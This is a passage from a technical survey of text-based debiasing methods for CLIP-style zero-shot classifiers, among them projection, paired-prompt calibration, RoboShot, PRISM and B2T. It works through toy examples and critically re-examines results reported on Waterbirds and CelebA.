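Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted a direction computed from differences between words, so whatever "she" and "he" have in common stayed in the word vectors. $P_0$ instead deletes the directions of the bias prompts themselves, including everything the prompts share. For example, the prompts for "blond hair" and "female" have a similarity of 0.85, so deleting the "female" direction from the "blond hair" embedding removes 0.85² = 72% of the embedding's squared length. Very little of this can be about gender, since "blond hair" also has a similarity of 0.77 with "male".

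Much of the shared part is probably harmless to remove, because it appears in both class prompts and cancels when the classifier compares them. If the cancellation isn't exact, the projection also changes the fixed preference for one class that comes from the average image embedding, and accuracy may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to water or gender. Some later methods avoid this by removing only differences between prompts.

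### When the bias prompt is also about the bird

In the two-coordinate bird example, where the first coordinate is the bird and the second is the background, the waterbird prompt was (0.6, 0.4) and the landbird prompt was (−0.6, −0.4). If the bias prompt points exactly along the background axis, (0, 1), projection turns the waterbird prompt into (0.6, 0). The classifier then correctly labels the landbird on water, at (−0.3, 0.7).

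A real bias prompt is unlikely to be this clean. Captions that mention an ocean often mention gulls, and by the log-ratio argument the word "ocean" should then move a little towards seabirds. Let the bias prompt have the direction (0.5, 0.866), which is 30 degrees off the background axis. Its dot product with the waterbird prompt is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.866 × 0.4 = 0.646, and projection gives

$$(0.6,\ 0.4)-0.646\times(0.5,\ 0.866)=(0.277,\ -0.160)$$

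Projection removes more than half of the bird component and flips the sign of the background component, so a water background now lowers the score for "waterbird". The table shows this score before and after projection.

| Picture | No correction | Exact direction (0, 1) | Tilted direction (0.5, 0.866) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −0.46 | −0.18 | +0.029 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | +0.10 (wrong) | −0.18 | −0.195 |
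| Waterbird on land | −0.10 (wrong) | +0.18 | +0.195 |
| Waterbird on water | +0.46 | +0.18 | −0.029 (wrong) |

The tilted projection corrects the classifier's errors on both rare groups but introduces errors on both common ones. On a test with mostly common-group pictures, this classifier would be less accurate than the uncorrected one.

If the bias prompt is off by an angle $\theta$, the corrected waterbird prompt points along $(\cos\theta,-\sin\theta)$. A waterbird on water is then classified correctly only if $0.3\cos\theta>0.7\sin\theta$, which means $\tan\theta<3/7$, or an angle below about 23 degrees. The limit is this strict partly because projection leaves only one direction in a two-dimensional space. CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and information about the bird's type can survive in many of them. A bias prompt that also captures some of the bird's type will still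 do damage there, though probably less.

There is some evidence that real prompts are tilted in this way. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) collected 800 to 1,000 pictures each of several animals and landscapes, and compared each prompt only with pictures that did not contain the thing it named. "A photo of a camel" was more similar to pictures of empty deserts than of empty pastures, and "a photo of desert" was more similar to pictures of camels than of cows. They found the same pattern for polar bears and glaciers, and for pandas and bamboo forests, but no similar difference between forest and desert for dogs. Dai and Joshi warn that correcting a classifier with bias prompts, as Chuang and colleagues do, could therefore have unexpected results.

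The warning seems right, although the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the text and image encoders. A desert prompt could be highly similar to an image of a camel because the prompt's embedding contains information about camels, or because the image's embedding contains information about deserts. Either would cause problems for a zero-shot classifier, but only the first would change the direction that the projection removes.

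Even an exact direction works for every picture only if a background adds roughly the same vector to the image embedding whatever object is in front of it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tested this by pasting random objects onto random backgrounds 300,000 times and comparing each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 for a network of similar size trained on ImageNet labels. These scores probably overstate how well a scene's embedding separates into object and background, because CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, which by itself makes the sum of any two resemble a third. The paper also reports that the text encoders behave more like word2vec than like language models that interpret each word in context, which helps explain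 why a method for word vectors also works on prompts.

### Calibrating with paired prompts

Chuang and colleagues expected bias prompts to be imprecise, so they also used paired prompts, which name the same class with different values of the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". A good correction should map both to nearly the same vector. The advantage over a bias prompt is that both prompts in a pair name the class, so subtracting one embedding from the other largely removes the class.

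The calibrated matrix $P$ is a compromise. It should stay close to the plain projection $P_0$ and also make the members of each pair similar. Let $S$ be the set of pairs, $z_i$ and $z_j$ the embeddings of one pair, and $d=z_i-z_j$ the difference between them. After the correction this difference is $Pd$, which should be short. The loss to minimise is therefore

$$L(P)=\lambda'\sum\|Pd\|^2+\|P-P_0\|^2,\qquad \lambda'=\frac{\lambda}{|S|}$$

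The sum runs over all pairs, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. The last term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The derivative of the first term with respect to $P$ is $2\lambda'P\sum dd^T$. Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

$$(P-P_0)+\lambda'P\sum dd^T=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P^*=P_0\Big(I+\lambda'\sum dd^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists, because adding outer products $dd^T$ to the identity matrix can't produce a matrix that maps a nonzero vector to zero. Like the plain projection, this method needs no training. Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained their gender direction from the same kind of matrix, $\sum dd^T$, but used pairs of words instead of pairs of prompts.

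The inverse matrix shrinks some directions and leaves others alone. Take the eigenvectors of $\sum dd^T$, and let $\sigma_k^2$ be the eigenvalue of the $k$-th one, which measures how strongly the pair differences point that way. The calibration multiplies a prompt's component along that eigenvector by

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda'\sigma_k^2}$$

A direction in which the pairs don't differ has $\sigma_k^2=0$ and keeps its full length. Suppose two pairs differ in the same direction and the members of each pair have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Each difference then has a squared length of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so $\sigma^2$ = 0.4. With $\lambda$ = 1000, the value that Chuang and colleagues use for classification, $\lambda'$ is 500 and the direction shrinks to 1/201 of its length, which practically deletes it. A small accidental difference between the prompts, with an eigenvalue of 0.001, would keep two-thirds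 of its length. Calibration is therefore close to a projection along the main differences, but it shrinks the minor ones less.

In the bird example, a user could drop the plain projection by setting $P_0=I$ and use only one pair, with the difference $d$ = (0, 1). With $\lambda'$ = 9, calibration divides the background component by 10 and leaves the bird component unchanged, so the waterbird prompt becomes (0.6, 0.04). The landbird on water then scores −0.152 for "waterbird" and the waterbird on water scores 0.208, so both are classified correctly, as are the two pictures on land.

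However, calibration can't repair a bad projection, because the formula for $P^*$ applies $P_0$ after the shrinking and so nothing restores what $P_0$ removes. With the tilted bias prompt from before, the waterbird prompt goes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.04) and then to (0.433, −0.250), and the waterbird on water is misclassified again, with a score of −0.045. Reversing the order would give (0.277, −0.016), which classifies all four pictures correctly, but that matrix doesn't minimise the loss. The pairs therefore mostly help with parts of the background that the bias prompts miss.

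Chuang and colleagues also describe the calibration in terms of a single prompt. Start from its original embedding $z_0$ and look for a nearby vector $z$ that is about equally similar to both members of each pair:

$$\min_z\ \|z-z_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}(z\cdot z_i-z\cdot z_j)^2$$

The same steps as above lead to

$$z^*=\Big(I+\lambda'\sum dd^T\Big)^{-1}z_0,\qquad P_0z^*=P^*z_0$$

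For "a photo of a doctor", this means that the corrected prompt should be as close to "a photo of a male doctor" as to "a photo of a female doctor". The equalising step for word vectors has a similar goal, but it moves the pair, whereas this method moves the class prompt, which is the vector the classifier uses. The balance holds for $z^*$, but multiplying by $P_0$ afterwards can upset it. In the tilted example, the final background component is −0.250 instead of nearly zero.

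This method is still in use. For image generation, *BioPro* (2025) starts with an orthogonal projection and adds a calibration term with a closed-form solution, which moves the embeddings of female prompts towards those of male prompts, or vice versa.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues formed pairs from five prompts per bird, such as "This is a picture of a landbird in the ocean." For CelebA they needed only two pairs, one contrasting male and female with dark hair and the other contrasting male and female with blond hair. The table shows accuracy without correction, with plain projection, and with calibrated projection. An asterisk marks two results that can't both be trusted.

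| Backbone | Correction | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 39.6% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Projection | 48.1% | 83.6% | 61.4%* | 86.4%* |
| ResNet-50 | Calibrated | 74.0% | 78.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | Projection | 61.4%* | 86.4%* | 71.1% | 87.0% |
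| ViT-L/14 | Calibrated | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |

The calibrated projection raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by 34 and 24 points on Waterbirds and by 6 and 3 points on CelebA. Average accuracy changed by about two points at most and fell only for ViT-L/14 on CelebA. The gains on Waterbirds are very large for a method that uses no images, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues later got only 60.8% and 58.9% for the two backbones. The 3.3-point gain for ViT-L/14 on CelebA amounts to only six photographs if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test split, as seems likely from the percentages.

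The results marked with an asterisk are for different backbones and datasets, yet they have the same worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap (25.0 points). This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one line is probably a copying error. Chuang and colleagues repeat the CelebA figures in another table. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024), which trains prompts on generated descriptions and uses both projection methods as baselines, repeats both lines unchanged, so it doesn't independently confirm either one.

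The test split has 180 blond men, so 61.4% can't be their accuracy, because 110 correct answers would be 61.1% and 111 would be 61.7%. If 61.4% were the accuracy on one of the two groups without blond hair, the average could not exceed about 85%, because those groups are so large. The worst group would therefore have to be blond women, whom the association between blond hair and women normally helps. That is possible if the projection overcorrected, as in the bird example. On Waterbirds, by contrast, 61.4% is 394 of the 642 waterbirds on one of the backgrounds.

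*Text-Only Training* also applied the plain projection to gender together with other attributes, on the same backbone and dataset. Worst-group accuracy for gender was between 73.6% and 82.2% in those tests, far above 61.4%. The CelebA line is therefore more likely to be the wrong one, but this evidence is circumstantial, and the true value could still be low.

Excluding both doubtful lines, plain projection raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and lowered it by 1.7 points, or about three photographs, for ViT-L/14 on CelebA. These results show that projection alone is unreliable, but not that it does serious harm on CelebA, a claim that depends on the 61.4% figure.

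Oddly, the smaller ResNet-50 also ends up ahead of ViT-L/14 in the worst group of both datasets. One possible reason is that the settings suit ResNet-50 better, since Chuang and colleagues report testing different settings only on that backbone.

### Which part of the correction does the work

Those further tests take the correction apart. All results in this table are for ResNet-50.

| Version | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
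|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration without projection | 55.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 200 | 71.8% | 80.8% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 400 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 1000 | 74.0% | 78.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Both, pairs without class names | 57.5% | 81.4% | 52.8% | 85.2% |

On CelebA, nearly all of the improvement comes from the calibration, and adding the projection contributes only 0.6 points. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to gender being easy to describe in prompts. Two pairs seem to be enough to find the direction.

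On Waterbirds, projection alone gains 8.5 points and calibration alone gains 16, but together they gain 34. Backgrounds vary in more ways than gender does in these datasets, and the two sets of prompts cover different variations. The bias prompts mention mountains, beaches and ports, which don't appear in the pairs. Accuracy also doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of bias removed. If the background still outweighs the bird after half of its influence is removed, the picture is still misclassified, and removing a bit more can then correct many pictures at once.

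The weight $\lambda$ matters much less than the choice of prompts. Increasing it from 200 to 1000 raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.2 points and lowers average accuracy by 2.1. The shrinkage formula predicts a small effect like this. In the earlier example with two pairs, a $\lambda$ of 200 already leaves only 2.4% of the unwanted component, and a $\lambda$ of 1000 leaves 0.5%. Chuang and colleagues chose 1000 after seeing that larger values did better on these same two datasets, so they did use labelled pictures to set up the method, but the differences are too small for this choice to explain the gains.

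In the last row of the table, the pairs name only the attribute, as in "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", without a hair colour. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds drops from 74.0% to 57.5%. On CelebA it drops to 52.8%, 23 points lower than with no correction.

A likely explanation is that "man" and "woman" differ in more than gender. If captions about women mention blond hair more often, the difference between the two embeddings will include some hair colour, and calibration will remove it from the class prompts. The tilted bias prompt had the same problem with the bird. When both prompts in a pair say "with blond hair", hair colour stays the same and mostly cancels. The pairs therefore have to fit the task. A matrix computed for classifying hair colour isn't safe to reuse for classifying occupations, though computing a new one takes little effort once the prompts exist.

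### Other attributes, and several at once

In their classification tests, Chuang and colleagues corrected only for backgrounds and gender. *Text-Only Training* tried the two methods on other attributes in CelebA, still with hair colour as the class and ResNet-50 as the backbone. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Spurious attribute | None | Projection | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubby | 61.9% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
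| Wearing a hat | 61.9% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Age | 77.9% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Calibration beats plain projection each time, but for age both do worse than the uncorrected classifier. For "chubby", 61.9% and 66.7% match 13 and 14 out of 21, so the worst group may be tiny and the improvement may be one or two photographs. The uncorrected results for "chubby" and hats are identical, including the average, which could be another error. If so, the gain for hats is uncertain too.

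The same paper corrected for several attributes together. Correcting for both gender and age with the calibrated method reduced worst-group accuracy for gender to 69.1%, compared with 75.9% for the uncorrected classifier and the 82.2% that Chuang and colleagues report for correcting gender alone. Correcting for gender and wavy hair gave 82.5%, and correcting for all three attributes gave 75.5%. The paper uses these results as baselines for a competing method, whose developers may have put less work into the baseline prompts.

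The problem with age makes sense, though, because older people often have grey hair. The embeddings of prompts about old age therefore probably include some information about hair colour, which this classifier has to recognise. Paired prompts should cancel part of that, but "an old celebrity with blond hair" is an unusual description, and the text encoder may not keep the hair colour fixed when the age changes. Wavy hair has no such obvious connection with colour. Every additional attribute deletes or shrinks more directions, and the risk depends on how much of the information about the class lies in them.

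## Can a language model find the biases to remove?

Nearly all the corrections so far depend on a person who already knows the bias and can write prompts for it. That is easy for Waterbirds, but a user with a new set of classes may not know what to write. A language model could suggest likely biases, because its training text contains many of the same associations as web captions.

### Removing some directions and boosting others

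RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, starts with two requests to ChatGPT. The first is "List the biased/spurious differences between [classes]", and the second asks for the true visual differences. For the birds, the first might return the pair "water background" and "land background", and the second the pair "long beak" and "short beak". The text encoder $g$ embeds the two answers $s_1$ and $s_2$ of a pair, and their difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction:

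$$v=\frac{g(s_1)-g(s_2)}{\|g(s_1)-g(s_2)\|}$$

Subtracting cancels whatever the two texts share, as it did for the word pairs in word2vec. ChatGPT's answers contain several pairs, so RoboShot replaces the harmful directions with an orthogonal basis, a set of perpendicular directions that span the same subspace, and does the same for the helpful directions.

RoboShot then corrects the image embedding $x$ instead of the class prompts. It deletes the component along each harmful direction $v$ and adds the component along each helpful direction $u$ a second time:

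$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v,\qquad\qquad x\leftarrow x+\frac{x\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

Adila and colleagues continue their bird example with imprecise answers. The landbird on water, at (−0.3, 0.7), originally scored 0.10 for "waterbird". Suppose the harmful direction is 0.9 water and 0.1 landbird, which is (−0.1, 0.9) in the coordinates used here. Leaving out the rescaling to length 1, removal gives

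$$(-0.3,\ 0.7)-\frac{0.66}{0.82}\,(-0.1,\ 0.9)=(-0.220,\ -0.024)$$

The score for "waterbird" is now −0.14, so the classifier correctly picks "landbird". The same direction has to work for every picture, and it does. The waterbird on land scores 0.14, and the two common groups score 0.24 and −0.24, all with the correct sign. The direction is about 6 degrees off the background axis, well within the 23-degree limit for a tilted bias prompt.

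The next step uses the helpful direction, which is 0.1 water and 0.9 landbird, or (−0.9, 0.1). Boosting moves the picture to (−0.434, −0.001) and its score to −0.26. This nearly doubles the lead of "landbird", which was already the right answer. In a real embedding, boosting can also change the answer, because it strengthens the bird component relative to everything else that remains.

### How precise do the answers have to be?

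Two theorems describe how errors in the language model's answers limit the method. They treat an embedding as a sum of $k$ concepts at right angles to each other. Let $\alpha_s$ be the amount of a harmful concept $s$ in the image before the correction and $A_s$ the amount afterwards. The direction for $s$ contains the concept itself with strength $\gamma_s$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on each of the other concepts. On average, the amount left after the correction satisfies

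$$|\mathbb{E}A_s|\le|\alpha_s|\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{k-1}{\gamma_s^2}+\sum_{t\neq s}\frac{1}{\gamma_t^2}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all the other harmful and helpful directions. For a helpful concept $r$, with an extra assumption about the signs of the harmful amounts,

$$\mathbb{E}A_r\ \ge\ \left(1+\frac{\gamma_r^2}{\gamma_r^2+(k-1)\,\sigma^2}\right)\alpha_r$$

Without noise, the harmful concept disappears and the helpful one doubles. The guarantees are weaker with noise, as an example with one direction of each kind, $\gamma$ = 1 and $\sigma$ = 0.1 shows. With three concepts, at most 3% of the harmful one remains and the helpful one grows at least 1.98-fold. With 101 concepts, the bound on the harmful one rises to 101%, which no longer guarantees any removal, and the guaranteed growth of the helpful one falls to 1.5-fold. A tighter bound for removal alone still allows half of the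 harmful concept to remain. Small errors spread over many concepts therefore add up, and CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

The theorems also assume that errors are random and average out to zero, but real errors are probably more systematic. If every answer about oceans tilts towards seabirds, as the tilted bias prompt did, collecting more answers won't cancel the tilt. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) calculate for a simplified model that RoboShot's worst-group accuracy drops quickly as the harmful direction moves away from the true one. They propose a competing method, but the bird example shows the same weakness.

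Using more words can improve a poor estimate of a bias direction. In one test on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues removed only the directions for "land" and "water", and worst-group accuracy rose just from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then had a language model list many concepts related to each word and averaged the concepts' embeddings. This raised worst-group accuracy to 55.1%, but average accuracy fell to 78.8%, compared with 86.6% without any correction.

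### RoboShot's results

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after RoboShot. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and the spurious attribute is the collection a photograph comes from.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | PACS, worst group | VLCS, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 → 54.4 | 80.7 → 82.0 | 72.7 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 86.3 | 20.5 → 33.0 |
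| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 88.7 → 79.9 | 74.3 → 82.6 | 79.8 → 83.9 | 4.2 → 12.6 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 → 41.0 | 72.0 → 50.9 | 77.2 → 83.4 | 77.1 → 73.8 | 33.0 → 39.8 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 → 54.8 | 90.1 → 78.5 | 79.7 → 77.2 | 82.6 → 89.5 | 24.7 → 25.0 |

On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy with BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, rose from 28.9% to 41.6%. Across all 17 tests, including this one, it rose in 14, and the average gain was 7.4 points. The abstract's figure of 15.98% comes from a wider comparison that includes several baselines and text datasets. The abstract also calls the loss in overall accuracy trivial, which is wrong for Waterbirds, where three of the four models lost 9 to 21 points.

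These losses occur because removing the background helps when the background contradicts the bird but hurts when it matches. Adila and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how far the correct class led in each kind of picture. ALIGN has an additional problem on Waterbirds. Its text encoder barely separates the harmful answers from the helpful ones, so the correction removes and boosts nearly the same things.

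Testing the two steps separately gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Test | No correction | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.3% | 82.8% | 73.1% | 82.6% |
| PACS, ViT-L/14 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| VLCS, ViT-L/14 | 4.2% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |

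All of the improvement on CelebA comes from removal. Only boosting helps on PACS, possibly because the first request asks how classes such as dogs and guitars differ, and they don't differ in drawing style. ALIGN would have gained six points on Waterbirds from boosting alone, but a user would need labelled pictures to find that out.

The orthogonal basis matters mainly when there are many classes. Each pair of classes produces its own helpful directions, many of them nearly identical, so without the basis RoboShot boosts the same feature repeatedly. On PACS with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy without the basis was 11.8%.

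Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. On Waterbirds, *SAGE* reports that worst-group accuracy fell from 41.0% to 27.6% for ResNet-50, which Adila and colleagues hadn't tested, and confirms the drop for ALIGN. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found gains on CelebA with all three CLIP backbones, but drops from 18.1% to 10.9% on the satellite photographs and from 44.8% to 32.8% on COVID-19 X-rays. The X-ray drop is less certain because each group seems to contain only a few dozen pictures.

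### Does it matter which language model answers?

Adila and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/32 tests with three weaker language models. Two of them, Flan-T5 and GPT-2, got sentence openings to complete, such as "[class] typically", instead of a request for a list. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Language model | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 27.9% | 72.7% | 82.1% | 20.5% |
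| ChatGPT | 54.4% | 80.5% | 86.3% | 33.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4% | 68.2% | 80.3% | 20.5% |
| GPT-2 | 39.9% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 26.1% |
| LLaMA | 36.5% | 82.0% | 71.9% | 18.2% |

With weaker language models, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy above the uncorrected classifier's in only six of twelve cases across four datasets, and lowered it in five. The paper concludes that RoboShot still beats the uncorrected classifier with these models, which is true for Waterbirds but not consistently across the four datasets. Current language models are far stronger than any of these, so their lists should contain fewer irrelevant answers. But a better list doesn't help if the image-text model's text encoder can't represent the difference, as happened with ALIGN.

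### Generating scenes and learning the correction

*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write descriptions of whole scenes. The first request to the model is for "potential bias attributes" of a classification task. The second is for scene templates with one slot for the class and one for the attribute, so that a program can fill in every combination, such as a waterbird in a forest and a landbird in the same forest.

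In a preliminary test, CLIP classified written descriptions of birds instead of pictures. It got at least 97% right in the two groups with the usual background but only 33% and 42% in the other two. This is further evidence that the text encoder itself contains the association between bird type and background.

PRISM uses the scenes to learn a matrix $P$ that transforms the embeddings. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of two scenes after this transformation. The loss adds up two kinds of penalty:

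- For two scenes with the same class and different attributes, the penalty is $1-c$, which is zero when the two embeddings point the same way.
- For two scenes with different classes and the same attribute, the penalty is $\max(0,\ c-m)$, which applies only when their similarity exceeds a margin $m$.

Suppose the scene "waterbird on water" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "waterbird on land" is at (0.6, −0.8). Their similarity is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the first penalty is 1.28. A matrix that deletes the second coordinate makes the two scenes identical and reduces the first penalty to zero. It also makes "landbird on water", at (−0.6, 0.8), the exact opposite of "waterbird on water", so the second penalty is zero.

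The first penalty has nearly the same effect as calibration with paired prompts. For vectors of length 1, $1-c$ is half the squared length of their difference, the quantity that calibration keeps small. On its own, this penalty would be lowest if $P$ mapped every text to the same vector. Calibration avoids this by staying close to the plain projection, and PRISM by keeping the classes apart. Training takes a single pass over the scenes and uses no images. The classifier then applies $P$ to both the image and the class prompts.

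PRISM-mini omits the training. The language model only lists attributes, and the method uses their embeddings to compute the plain projection $P_0$. It applies $P_0$ to both images and prompts, but projecting the images does not change the predicted class. This is because $P_0$ is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so $(P_0x)\cdot(P_0z)=x\cdot P_0z$. PRISM-mini is therefore the plain projection of Chuang and colleagues with bias prompts from a language model.

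| Backbone | Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | None | 36.4% | 89.3% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | PRISM-mini | 69.5% | 92.6% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | PRISM | 84.2% | 93.6% | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 38.3% | 92.8% | 75.8% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | PRISM-mini | 62.0% | 91.7% | 70.3% | 79.2% |
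| ResNet-50 | PRISM | 70.2% | 91.9% | 83.3% | 89.0% |

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, PRISM raises worst-group accuracy by 48 points and also improves the average. PRISM-mini is less reliable and makes ResNet-50 worse on CelebA. Its advantage over handwritten bias prompts is also smaller than the paper suggests. The paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% for plain projection on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, but that is Chuang and colleagues' figure for the uncorrected classifier. They reported 61.4% with projection, though that figure also has problems.

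Molahasani and colleagues attribute PRISM's weaker Waterbirds result with ResNet-50 partly to the dataset's small size and strong correlation. This is doubtful because neither the encoder nor PRISM is trained on the Waterbirds images. More likely, the encoder itself separates bird from background less well.

The choice of language model has a large effect here too. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, the worst-group accuracies were:

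| Language model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B) | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9% | 90.1% |

With the last two, the corrected classifier has lower worst-group accuracy than the uncorrected one, at 72.8%. o1 did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o mini, so capability isn't the only factor. The best number of scenes and the best margin (0.6) also come from comparing worst-group accuracies on these datasets. PRISM can run without images, but finding settings this good would require labelled images.

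### Reading the bias from the classifier's errors

Instead of asking what might go wrong, a user can look at what did. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, call their method Bias-to-Text, or B2T. It runs a classifier on labelled pictures and uses a captioning model to describe the misclassified pictures of each class. A program then extracts common keywords from the captions. Some of these, such as "bird", are common in all the pictures, so B2T checks each keyword $a$ with a score:

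$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and a set of pictures, and the two sets are the misclassified and correctly classified pictures of the class. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 (apparently in hundredths) and "bird" about zero. These keywords come from the errors of an ordinary classifier trained on Waterbirds. Kim and colleagues also applied B2T to CLIP itself on ImageNet and found that CLIP often mistakes ants for bees when the picture contains a flower.

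To correct CLIP, they put the keywords into the class prompts and averaged the resulting embeddings, much as the ideal-words method does. Worst-group accuracy depended on which keywords they used:

| Words added to the prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 76.2% |
| The usual group names | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Keywords with positive scores | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| Keywords with negative scores | 45.4% | 72.9% |

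Specific keywords such as "ocean" helped more than the general group names, and keywords that failed the check made results worse. A high score still doesn't prove a bias. In ImageNet, B2T found the keyword "bee" for images labeled as flies that seemed to be misclassified, but the images showed bees and the labels were wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore leave the final decision to a person. They also warn that captioning models may describe medical and satellite images poorly, though users in these fields could need the help most.

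### When the list is wrong

An irrelevant suggestion often does little damage, because removing one direction out of hundreds leaves most of the embedding intact. Removing a feature that defines the class is much more serious. If RoboShot removed the bird axis (1, 0) in the two-coordinate example, only the background would be left to determine each prediction, and the landbird on water would score 0.28 for "waterbird" instead of 0.10.

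Boosting can go wrong in a similar way. Waterbirds do live near water, so a language model could reasonably list habitat among the true differences. Doubling the background component would raise the landbird's score for "waterbird" to 0.38. RoboShot prompts the language model for visual differences, which lowers this risk but doesn't rule it out.

Omissions are harder to notice. Sarridis and colleagues point out that each spurious attribute multiplies the number of groups, and the classifier has to avoid all the shortcuts at once. Two classes and three attributes with two values each make 16 groups. If the language model lists only two of the attributes, a test on the resulting eight groups can look good while the third attribute still causes errors within them. Some biases are specific to one dataset. Lu and colleagues describe skin photographs in which coloured patches often appear next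 to harmless lesions. Asking a language model a general question about harmless and dangerous lesions may not bring up the patches. B2T could find them from the classifier's errors, but only if the generated captions include them.

The good results on Waterbirds may also partly reflect memorisation. Many papers describe this dataset's bias in nearly the same words as RoboShot's request, so a recent language model could answer "water background" from memory. PRISM's request gives a further hint by mentioning CLIP and including an example about pandas, camels, bamboo and deserts. Neither paper reports a test of whether the model discovered the bias or recalled it.

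RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12 points with GPT-2's answers and by 26.5 points with ChatGPT's. OpenAI trained GPT-2 before the Waterbirds paper came out, so memory of the benchmark can't explain the whole effect. ChatGPT's larger gain could come from better general knowledge or from familiarity with the benchmark, and telling these apart would require a test on biases that nobody has written about.

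## Do the image embeddings have to be corrected too?

Chuang and colleagues change only the class prompts, RoboShot changes the image embeddings, and PRISM changes both. Lu and colleagues argue against correcting the text alone, because this could spoil the match between text and image embeddings. The image embeddings are biased in one sense, since the embedding of a gull at sea has a large sea component. But in the two-coordinate bird example, removing the background from either the text or the image embeddings was enough.

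### What projecting the prompts already does

As with PRISM-mini, once the prompts are projected, projecting the images too doesn't change any score. For an orthogonal projection $P$, a prompt $z$ and an image $x$, $(Pz)\cdot(Px)=(Pz)\cdot x=z\cdot(Px)$. In the bird example, the landbird on water scores −0.18 for "waterbird" whether we project the prompt, the image or both.

Many classifiers scale the image embedding back to length 1 after projecting it. This divides the image's scores for all classes by the same number, so the predicted class doesn't change. Rescaling the projected prompts can change the class, because some prompts lose more of their length than others, but this happens whether or not the images are projected.

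Rescaling the images does matter in a search, where one query ranks many images. Suppose the corrected query is (1, 0, 0), where the coordinates stand for bird, background and everything else. Image A is (0.5, 0.8, 0.33) and image B is (0.6, 0, 0.8), so B ranks first, with a score of 0.6 against 0.5. Projecting out the background leaves B unchanged but shortens A to length 0.6. Scaling A back to length 1 raises its score to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, so A now ranks first.

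A similar rule holds for any fixed matrix $M$, because $z\cdot Mx=(M^Tz)\cdot x$. Both steps of RoboShot are linear and use the same directions for every image, so changing the class prompts once could produce the same predictions without changing the image embeddings. The same goes for PRISM. A classifier has to treat different images differently to do something that no prompt correction can do.

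### Removing part of the bias from both sides

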